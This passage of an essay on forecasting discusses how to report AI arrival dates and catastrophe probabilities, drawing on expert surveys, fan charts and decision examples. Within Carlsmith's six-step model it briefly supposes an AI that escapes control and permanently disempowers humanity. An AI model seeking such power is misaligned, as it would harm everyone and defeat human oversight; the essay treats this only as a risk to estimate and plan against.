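| Two quantiles | 20% by 2029 and 80% by 2066 | No |
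| 80% interval | 2028 to 2070 | No |
| Probability by period | 50% before 2032, 0% from 2032 to 2054, 50% later | Yes |
| Separate scenarios | Even odds of an early world with a median of mid-2029 and a late one with a median of 2064 | Yes |

Adamczewski recommends reporting two quantiles for ESPAI, and suggests writing that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. Attaching a percentage to each year makes it harder to mistake either year for a deadline. Adamczewski would also round the years to 2050 and 2100, which loses nothing of value.

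For writers who need something even simpler, Adamczewski suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This is better than a median alone, but it leaves out the percentages, so readers don't learn about the 40% chance of a date outside the range. The forecaster in the table would have to say "most likely between 2029 and 2066", even though that period includes 22 years in which they expect nothing to happen.

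An 80% interval covers more of the probability, and Ord thinks it is a decent way to express which dates a person finds credible. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve to an intelligent policymaker. The policymaker concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance it falls outside even that range. Ord considers this a better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

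A forecast that gives a range of dates should also give the chance that the event never happens, or does not happen before some final date. Otherwise readers may treat the end of the range as the latest possible date. One sentence could report the LEAP result for AGI by giving the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 first, then the conditional median and quartiles.

Giving a probability for each period takes more space but can reveal a gap. For example, Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, which is a meaningful period for people who have to make plans. But badly chosen periods can hide the gap, as badly chosen bins can in a survey.

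Separate forecasts for each scenario come naturally to a forecaster who thinks in scenarios, but they are incomplete without the probability of each one. The AI Futures Project's current approach has this weakness. The Project considers a forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress more informative than one that tries to allow for every possible slowdown. But readers who want to know what will actually happen have to supply the missing probability themselves. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay top-expert-dominating AI until at least 2028, the November forecast of 35–65% becomes about 25–45%.

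### Watching for signs of one world or the other

Murray also recommends looking for indicators of which world we are in. An indicator is more useful the more its likely readings differ between the two worlds. In the growth example, the forecaster gives fast growth a 46% chance. If an indicator has an 80% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one, seeing it raises the probability of fast growth to 77%. If those chances are 60% and 50%, seeing it raises the probability only to about 51%.

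Reporting the probability of each possible economy also makes the update easier to understand. After the strong sign, the mean growth forecast rises from 8% to 12%. Someone who saw only the mean might think the forecaster now expected growth of 12%, when only the odds of the two possible economies have changed.

The AI Futures Project similarly compares real events with those in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, to estimate how fast the world is moving along the same path. In August 2026, it put the pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. The automated coder would arrive in March 2027 at 90% of the scenario's pace, in mid-2027 at 75%, and in October 2027 at 70%.

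The comparison also revealed errors in the scenario. China had not consolidated its AI projects as described, and the largest error was in public attention to AI, at least by the survey measure the project had chosen. A revised median would not include these useful details. But a pace estimate assumes that the world will keep following the scenario's path. If rapid progress and a coming plateau look alike until 2027, forecasters cannot tell them apart by tracking the pace in 2026.

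### Fan charts

Central banks have long used fan charts to show uncertainty. The Bank of England began publishing them for inflation in 1996. Shaded bands, darkest in the middle, widen further into the future as uncertainty grows, and together they hold 90% of the probability. The chart has no single line that a reader could mistake for the future.

A fan chart suits a belief with one peak. The Bank of England built its fans from a curve that could be lopsided but had only one peak. Drawing the bands from quantiles instead would still misrepresent a belief with two peaks. In the growth example with a 54% weight on slow growth, a central band with 30% of the probability would run from 2.2% to 12.9%, so the darkest part of the chart would cover the growth rates that the forecaster considers least likely. A chart that used darker shading for more likely growth rates would show two separate streaks.

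In 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop fan charts, which show uncertainty as shaded bands, and publish alternative scenarios. He found that the charts had weak conceptual foundations and that the public paid them little attention. His advice fits forecasts of AI's economic effects at least as well, because scenarios can include the reasons growth might be 2% or 15%, which fan charts leave out.

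The nearest equivalent for dates is a cumulative curve with a shaded band, such as the one Adamczewski drew for ESPAI. But that band shows how much experts disagree, while a fan chart's bands show how uncertain one forecast is. The two look alike, so a chart needs a label that explains what the shading means. Adamczewski shaded only the middle half of the experts' curves because a 95% band would have filled almost the whole chart.

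### How readers take a range

Forecasters may worry that giving a range will make them look less trustworthy. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed when uncertainty was stated, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague verbal statements that the figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges lowered trust less.

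In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to decide whether to pay for salting roads, given a forecast of the overnight low temperature. People who were also told the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature became less willing to act on them. This effect was weaker among those who were told the uncertainty.

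These results are encouraging, but they come from easier cases. The trust experiments used facts such as official statistics, whose ranges are usually narrow, and the road managers learned the next morning whether the forecast had been right. A range from 2027 to after 2050 is much wider, and readers may wait decades to find out how good it was.

People can also misunderstand what a range refers to. Savelli and Joslyn found in 2013 that when they drew the uncertainty in a temperature forecast as a bar, some people took its ends for the day's high and low. Readers could make a similar mistake with the shortest of Adamczewski's sentences. They might take "between 2048 and 2103" to describe a process that starts in 2048 and finishes in 2103, when it is meant to describe uncertainty about a single date.

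Publishing a single year may also damage trust later. Ord writes in the Forethought essay that academics may hope people will understand a named year as a median, but that most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Because so many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, Ord expects some readers to dismiss its authors, or the wider community concerned about AI risk, if 2027 passes uneventfully. This is Ord's judgment rather than an experimental result, but press coverage supports it. In January 2026, a year before 2027 began, journalists were already writing about a missed or postponed date.

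The main objection to ranges is that they sound uninformative. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to a hundred years from now, and someone who asks when AGI will arrive may reasonably feel that this answer tells them nothing. Ord partly accepts this. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that the best short answer is "We don't know" rather than a year. He warns that a government minister might take this as permission to assume whichever date is convenient, but insists it means that every date experts find credible needs attention.

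Saying only "we don't know" also leaves out important differences between forecasters. Ord and Kokotajlo could both have said it in early 2026, but Kokotajlo gave an even chance of AI that matches top experts by the end of 2030, while Ord gave only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. Much of that gap is real disagreement about the next few years, though the milestones are not identical.

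When a reader finds a date range uninformative, the best answer is often a probability for a near date. "About a 1 in 5 chance within five years, and an even chance by 2038" is nearly as short as a median and gives much more information about the risk of early arrival. If the forecast has two separate peaks, the forecaster also needs to explain what would decide between them.

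## Is one probability of catastrophe misleading in the same way?

One probability is the whole forecast for a yes-or-no event such as a catastrophe, whereas a single date leaves out most of a forecaster's probability curve. People understand a 10% risk as a one-in-ten chance that the catastrophe happens, not as a prediction of a partial one.

A forecaster may still be unsure how large the risk is. If the risk depends on which of several possible worlds is the real one, the overall probability is the average of the risks in each world, weighted by how likely that world is. This is the law of total probability, which also relates scenario forecasts to an overall forecast.

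Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, so the overall risk is 10%. Someone who has to make one fixed choice before learning anything more should treat this like a risk known to be 10%, because the expected payoff of any bet on the catastrophe depends only on the overall risk.

### What an average risk leaves out

The ninth LEAP wave, from May and June 2026, shows how much the risk level can vary between worlds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered once for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

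| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high after rapid progress, which is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The rapid row also implies that the risk rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by about half that afterward. The 10% figure is therefore only the risk by one particular date.

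If slow and rapid progress are equally likely, the average risk by 2100 is 6%, which is not the median expert's estimate for either scenario. A forecaster who says 6% today is not wrong, but should expect to revise that figure to nearer 2% or 10% by the end of 2030. The equal weights are only an illustration. The economists in the survey on AI's economic effects gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and if all other scenarios carried the same risk as slow progress, the average risk would be about 3%.

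This matters to anyone who can wait before acting. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 4 units would remove the risk entirely. The table gives the expected cost of three policies:

| Policy | Slow world | Rapid world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguard | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Always buy it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Buy it only after seeing rapid progress | 2 | 4 | 3 |

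The 6% figure is enough to show that always buying the safeguard is better than never buying it. It isn't enough to identify the third policy, which costs the least because it saves the 4 units in the world where the safeguard isn't worth its price.

A buyer who waits until the end of 2030 is unprotected until then. The median expert puts 1 of the rapid world's 10 percentage points of risk in that period, which raises the average cost of waiting from 3 to 3.5. If the delay left more than 2 of the 10 points uncovered, buying now would be better. The buyer also has to recognize rapid progress. Someone who mistakes one world for the other a quarter of the time would pay 4 on average, the same as someone who always buys.

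Waiting also makes sense only if the safeguard is worth its price at some of the possible risk levels and not at others. An average of 6% could come from worlds with risks of 5% and 7%. The safeguard would be worth buying in both, so there would be no reason to wait.

With a weaker safeguard, the average can mislead in the opposite direction. If spending the same 4 units removed only half of the risk, the safeguard would prevent an average loss of 3, so someone who knew only the 6% figure would reject it. In the rapid world it would prevent a loss of 5 and be worth buying. The buyer needs to know how much a policy changes the risk, which even an accurate probability of catastrophe does not show. Avital Morris, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, proposes asking forecasters how likely an event is under different policies.

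Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so their answers already allow for some safeguards. LEAP's figures are therefore not forecasts of what would happen if nobody took precautions.

The speed of AI progress also affects how AI compares with other dangers. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. A government that divided its safety budget according to the average of the two shares would spend too little on AI if progress were rapid and too much if it were slow.

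### A spread of risks with a mean of 10% and a headline of 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates argues that the spread of risk levels deserves more attention than any average. Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, invited challenges to its own estimates of AI risk. The essay's headline figure is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, if AGI is invented.

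The calculation uses a model from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps. There are strong incentives to build and use AGI, and safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task, but it gets the chance to do a lot of damage. It then becomes powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently, and this outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened.

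Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates instead drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a risk of about 1%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

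The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in these simulations, converted back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the simulated probabilities is about 9.7%. Several readers objected that the ordinary mean is the right figure for a bet, and the law of total probability supports them. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

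In the safeguard example, using the wrong average would lead to a bad decision. The geometric mean of the odds for risks of 2% and 10% corresponds to a probability of 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. A buyer who used that figure would refuse to pay 5 units for a safeguard that prevents an average loss of 6.

Random sampling does not lower the mean either. When the steps are independent, the average product equals the product of the ordinary averages. The first estimate was 18.7% instead of about 9.7% because Bates had also averaged the answers for each step as odds, which gives higher figures when most answers are high. The spread of opinion therefore doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. The geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to pool forecasts from different people, which partly defends Bates's approach, but the essay presents the simulated risks as possible worlds. Bates also plays down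 the 1.6% and regards the distribution as the main result.

The distribution also has problems, because it combines one person's answer to the first step with other people's answers to the rest. Someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them. Suppose one person gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives overall risks of 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25%. Bates acknowledges that the method breaks down when the answers to different steps are correlated. Some respondents also said that their beliefs about a step had two peaks, which the survey gave them no way to enter.

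The result also depends on the model's structure. Catastrophe requires all six steps, so a low probability for any one of them makes the overall probability low. If any one of six separate routes could lead to catastrophe, a single high probability would be enough to make the overall risk high, and the same method would produce mostly high-risk worlds. Bates looked for other models with explicit probabilities but found only ten reviews that put different numbers into Carlsmith's.

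Bates's practical advice holds up better than the 1.6% figure. Bates recommends preparing at least two strategies and spending much more on finding out which world we live in. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of AGI's economic benefit to stay safe, while in a low-risk world they might treat AI much as they now treat natural pandemics. This approach is the third policy in the safeguard table, and it works only if we can tell the worlds apart in time.

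A forecaster can split the same 6% risk into many sets of worlds. It could be an even chance of 5% or 7%, an even chance of 2% or 10%, or a 6% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 94% chance that it is impossible. All three average to 6%, but a split is only useful if people can find out which world they are in before they have to decide what to do. LEAP's split is useful because people will be able to see how capable AI is in 2030. Bates's simulated worlds mostly reflect disagreement between respondents, and there may be no way to settle who is right before it is too late to act.

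Bates suggests investigating whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power, because answers to that question did much to separate the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones. But finding early signs has proved difficult. Morris reports that in a 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the long-term dangers but gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions meant to predict them. Learning those answers would not show which group was right. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with ways of finding questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of AI risk.

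### Summaries of many people's estimates

Anyone summarizing a survey also has to choose an average. In the 2023 ESPAI round, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

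The two figures differ so much because some researchers gave very high answers. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. For a yes-or-no event, a linear pool is the mean of the probabilities, so someone who trusted every researcher equally would put the risk at 16.2%. The 5% is the median researcher's answer. A newspaper could accurately report either figure, but readers would get very different ideas of how worried the field is.

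Disagreement was even wider in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

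These medians differ much less than the individual answers do. Seven participants put the probability of AI extinction at exactly zero. Among the experts and superforecasters who gave a positive number, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. With a spread this wide, a few people can determine the mean. If one forecaster in a hundred answered 37% and the rest answered one in a million, the mean would be 0.37%, or 3,700 times the median.

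The experts and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The groups may also have differed from the start in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

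People may not even have a stable number in mind. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause differed by a factor of about 750,000 depending on how they were asked. It was 5% when they answered as a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike.

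The two versions differed in both the form of the answer and the examples, so either could have caused the change. People usually see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as a party winning an election, and may think of 1% as the smallest reasonable answer. The list of rare events could have lowered answers by making people think in millionths. An employee of the institute, commenting personally on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even if the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only 100, a median of 3% could have been 0.03% with the other format.

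According to Morris, people mostly treat the probability of a very unlikely event as zero, but they tend to give it too much weight when asked to think about it in a survey. One possible solution is to ask whether the risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as the risk from lightning.

### Why p(doom) figures rarely match

People in AI often call their estimate of the risk their "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists published figures from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%.

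Some of this range reflects real disagreement about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety. Averaging the two camps' probabilities could produce a figure near 50% that hardly anyone in either camp would accept, but each person's own figure would still be a complete forecast of whatever event they had in mind.

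That event varies a great deal, as do the deadline and the assumptions. Even estimates that seem to describe the same danger can differ on all three. A July 2026 report, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), gives a one-in-five chance within five years. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The table compares it with the other estimates:

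| Source | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions | Five years | None stated | 20% |
| LEAP, ninth wave | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| LEAP, ninth wave | Over 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | 2% or 10% |
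| XPT superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| ESPAI | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| Bates | Out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity | None | AGI exists | 9.7% |

(The last figure is the mean of the simulated risks, and the LEAP, XPT and ESPAI figures are medians.)

The two LEAP rows come from the same experts in the same month. They thought that by 2050 AI would more likely than not cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths, but they gave at most a 5% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity. A headline that called either event an "AI catastrophe" could alarm or reassure readers, depending on which probability it quoted. The Axios figure includes cases where AI only gains dangerous weapons capabilities, so it isn't the chance that millions will die.

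Estimates of catastrophe can differ partly because they rest on different assumptions, even when nobody disagrees about the danger. Carlsmith's report put the risk at about 5% by 2070, later raised to about 10%, while the Future Fund's estimate was 15%. As Bates points out, Carlsmith's figure includes the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI by 2070, whereas the Future Fund's is conditional on AGI existing and sets no deadline for the catastrophe. Someone who thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving, and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, should put the overall risk at 9% if AGI is the only source of danger.

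Several of these differences often occur at once, and nobody can separate their effects. Kestin and Soares asked the ESPAI question at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose among seven ranges instead of typing a number. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. In ESPAI, it was 5%. The added assumption, the ranges and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap between ESPAI and the answers before the talk, but much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk with that title.

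Changing the event and the deadline can also narrow the gap between opposing forecasts. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. When the question covered a broader set of harms over the next 1,000 years, the answers were 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

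### One probability or a range

Some forecasters refuse to give a p(doom) for these reasons. The main argument against refusing is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Someone who cares only about average costs is acting as if the risk were at least 4% if they pay 4 units for the safeguard, and at most 4% if they decline. Stating the number lets other people challenge it, compare it with the forecaster's other beliefs and track how it changes.

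A defender of single probabilities can also accept every criticism of the 6% figure in the LEAP example. On this view, the figure is right for a decision that nobody can postpone. If the decision can wait, the forecaster should also give the probabilities for slow and rapid progress, which are again single numbers. The defender would thus supplement an uninformative probability with others, each for a clearly defined event and condition.

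The opposing view is that some evidence is too weak to justify any exact number. A forecaster may have no reason to prefer 3% to 8%, and may find that their answer changes with the wording of the question. Advocates of imprecise probabilities say that the forecaster should then report the whole range, for example 2–10%, without assigning weights within it. If the forecaster did assign weights, the law of total probability would reduce the range to a single number, its weighted mean.

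The range better reflects what the forecaster knows, but it doesn't always settle what to do. The safeguard is worth buying at every probability from 2% to 10% if it costs 1 unit, and at none of them if it costs 12. If it costs 4 units, the answer depends on which part of the range is right, so the forecaster needs another rule to decide.

One option is to act on the highest probability in the range. According to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle argue for a version of this, saying that if forecasters can't reliably tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. But the highest figure may have the least evidence behind it. If the forecaster widened the range to 2–30% out of caution, without anyone having learned anything new about AI, this rule would justify paying up to 30 units for a safeguard instead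 of 10.

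## When does planning on a single number lead to a worse decision?

The best plan for an uncertain future can differ from the best plan for the average future. *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) gives the example of a statistician who drowns while fording a river that is three feet deep on average. It also describes a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic each month because average demand is 5,000.

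Suppose monthly demand is either 4,000 or 6,000 units, with equal odds. Each unsold unit wastes $50, and each missing unit costs $150 in emergency deliveries. Stocking 5,000, the average demand, costs $50,000 in slow months and $150,000 in busy ones, an average of $100,000. Stocking 6,000 costs $100,000 in slow months and nothing in busy ones, an average of $50,000.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that calculating with an average gives the right answer only if the system is linear, meaning that each extra unit of input changes the result by the same amount. In Murray's growth example, a forecast of 8% gives the correct expected size of the economy after one year. Over ten years growth compounds, so the relationship is no longer linear. The economy grows to 1.2 times its original size at 2% a year and 4 times at 15%, so with the 54/46 weights its expected size is 2.5 times the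 original. Growth of 8% a year gives only 2.2 times. A finance ministry that budgeted for 2.2 times would overestimate the economy by about three-quarters if growth were 2% and underestimate it by almost half if growth were 15%.

Sometimes planning on the average does little harm. *IE 495*, a set of lecture notes, describes a farmer who must choose how much of each crop to plant before knowing the year's yields. With a plan that accounts for good, average and bad yields, the farmer earns $108,390 a year in the long run. Planting as if yields were sure to be average brings in $107,240, about 1% less. A perfect forecast each year would raise earnings to $115,406, so this farmer would gain much more from perfect forecasts than from planning for the range of yields.

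### When one number is enough

A planner choosing when a safeguard should be ready can use the mean arrival date for AI if the harm from being early or late grows with the square of the number of years between the two, as with squared-error scores. A planner who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2060 should then aim for 2044. So the mean can be a good basis for a plan even when it falls in the gap between two peaks.

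Often each year of error has a fixed cost instead. Suppose a safeguard costs a for every year it stands idle before AI arrives, and b for every year it comes too late. As with pinball loss, the best completion date d is then a quantile, given by

F(d) = a/(a + b)

where F(d) is the probability that AI arrives by d. If a year of lateness costs nine times as much as a year of idleness, the planner should use the 10% quantile. In Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder, that is June 2027, about two and a half years before the median. The long tail beyond 2070 has no effect on the choice.

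In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney tentatively suggests that people working on AI safety should plan around the 30th percentile of their forecasts. Under the formula, this would be right if lateness were about 2.3 times as bad as idleness. Delaney chose that percentile by informally weighing reasons to focus on earlier or later dates, and calls the result "very simplistic".

A planner making a yes-or-no decision may need only the probability that AI arrives by one date. If an emergency plan costs 2 units and is worth 10 if AI arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise, it is worth buying when the chance of arrival by then is above 20%, whatever the probabilities for other dates.

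In all these cases, the planner is deciding when to be ready or whether to act. A single date is much less useful when early and late arrival call for different kinds of work.

### Two dates and three plans

Suppose again that AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2060, with equal odds. An emergency plan is worth 10 if AI arrives in 2028 and nothing otherwise. Slow field-building, such as training researchers and founding institutions, is worth 10 if AI arrives in 2060 and nothing otherwise. A plan made for the mean date, 2044, is too slow for the first case and too hurried for the second, so it is worth 3 either way.

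| Plan | If 2028 | If 2060 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Field-building only | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan tuned to 2044 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half the effort on each, proportional returns | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half the effort on each, square-root returns | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Planning for the mean date gives the lowest average benefit. If returns are proportional to effort, splitting the effort equally between the two specialized plans gives the same average benefit as choosing one, but removes the risk of getting nothing. However, the first researcher on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. If returns grow with the square root of effort, half the effort produces about 71% of the full benefit of 10, so splitting yields about 7.1 whichever date is right.

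Splitting the staff between plans can also be a mistake. If each plan achieved nothing until it had at least three-quarters of the available staff, an equal split would be worth zero. A compromise can still be the best choice if its value is high enough. For example, a middle plan worth 8 in either case would beat every row of the table.

The planner might do even better by taking the plans in order, putting everything into the emergency plan until 2028 and then starting to build the field if AI has not arrived. If the late start reduced the value of field-building from 10 to 8, the average would be 9. Delaney similarly argues for focusing on early arrival because there will be time to change strategy if AI comes later, but notes that some work, such as building a community, has to go through many stages and cannot be rushed at the end. Real forecasts also seldom have a date after which the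 early scenario is clearly over.

### Ord's case for hedging

In the essay for Forethought, Ord applies this kind of reasoning to Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, divided by US presidential term. A government that prepared only for AI arriving in the next term, the most likely at 35%, would have a 28% chance of preparing too late and a 37% chance of preparing too early. It would be unprotected if AI came early and would not use the extra time if AI came late.

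Ord compares a minister who assumes the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for certainty is no better, because strong evidence will probably come only when AI is about to transform the world, and by then only blunt, hurried measures will be possible.

Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more of this. People who already work on AI risk may focus on early arrival so much that they are betting on it, though Ord is unsure because nobody has a full picture of their work.

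Ord's examples of work that pays off only after years include founding a research field or an organization, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, changing careers, rising through a large institution and training students. A book takes about five years to have much effect. On Ord's forecast, the risk that transformative AI arrives before then reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

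Someone with Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast would have seen a 50% chance of advanced AI arriving before a new book could have its effect. If they treated their median as a deadline, they would have thought the book almost worthless. Using the whole distribution, they would have valued it at about half of what it would be worth if AI were certain to arrive later, which could still make it their best project.

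Ord adds that if advanced AI arrives late, it would arrive in a very different world. By 2035 the leading AI companies and political leaders could have changed, and unemployment could be much higher. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians are therefore less valuable than they seem to someone who expects AI soon.

US controls on exports of advanced chips to China may have been based on too narrow a range of dates. According to Ord, the White House considered the risk that the controls would push China to develop its own chip industry, but it was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build that industry. Ord does not document how officials weighed this risk, and the benefits if AI arrives early might still justify the controls. But judging whether they do also requires estimating the harm if AI arrives later.

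The clearest example of planning from one date is Ord's own earlier essay on when to do different kinds of work against existential risk. Using the median dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for leading AI researchers, Ord concluded that there were "something like 25 to 35 years" before most of the risk from AI would occur. He therefore favored spending the next decade mainly on strategy, training and movement building, and leaving most specialist research until later.

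But a median of 2040 leaves half the probability before 2040, and the same survey's median date for a 10% chance was 2022. Ord later added a note saying the possibility of early arrival was a major reason to do some specialist research sooner. He credited the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt with the argument.

### Does early arrival deserve extra weight?

Cotton-Barratt's argument is about leverage, the amount of good an extra unit of work does in a given scenario. A planner should weight each scenario by its probability multiplied by its leverage. If the emergency plan in the earlier example were worth 30 instead of 10, the best split under square-root returns would be 90% for the emergency plan and 10% for field-building. If the chance of early arrival then fell to one in four, the best split would be equal again.

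Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares human-level AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with its arriving 20 to 70 years away (L, for later). Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so the paper assumes that the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work then helps in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total work that people will have done before AI arrives. If AI comes soon, that total is smaller and each unit counts for more. The relative value of work on the two scenarios is

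v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n measures how relevant today's work will be to it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is about 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth roughly three times as much as one on later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

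A second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later, and that this growth continues until AI arrives. Under this model, work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. The inputs are also very uncertain. Estimates of the third ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and changing only that input moves the first model's answer from about 0.5 to about 10. Cotton-Barratt advised keeping a portfolio of work on both scenarios, with perhaps more on early arrival than people were doing at the time.

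A more recent example is *Timelines to what?*, from Multiplier, a newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective, but only until the end of 2036.

If this person treats their median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, as a deadline, the two options are tied. They get seven ordinary years of work without the degree, or five years worth 1.4 each with it. If the median were a year later, the degree would be better, by 8.4 to 8. If it were a year earlier, the degree would be worse, by 5.6 to 6. Using the whole distribution instead of the median makes the degree slightly better.

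The newsletter then replaces the date of transformative AI with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about it. It uses rough weights that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. Finally, it multiplies the weight before 2029 by 3 and the weight after 2036 by one-third to allow for leverage, and rescales the results to total 100%:

| Period | Importance of decisions | After adjusting for leverage |
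|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

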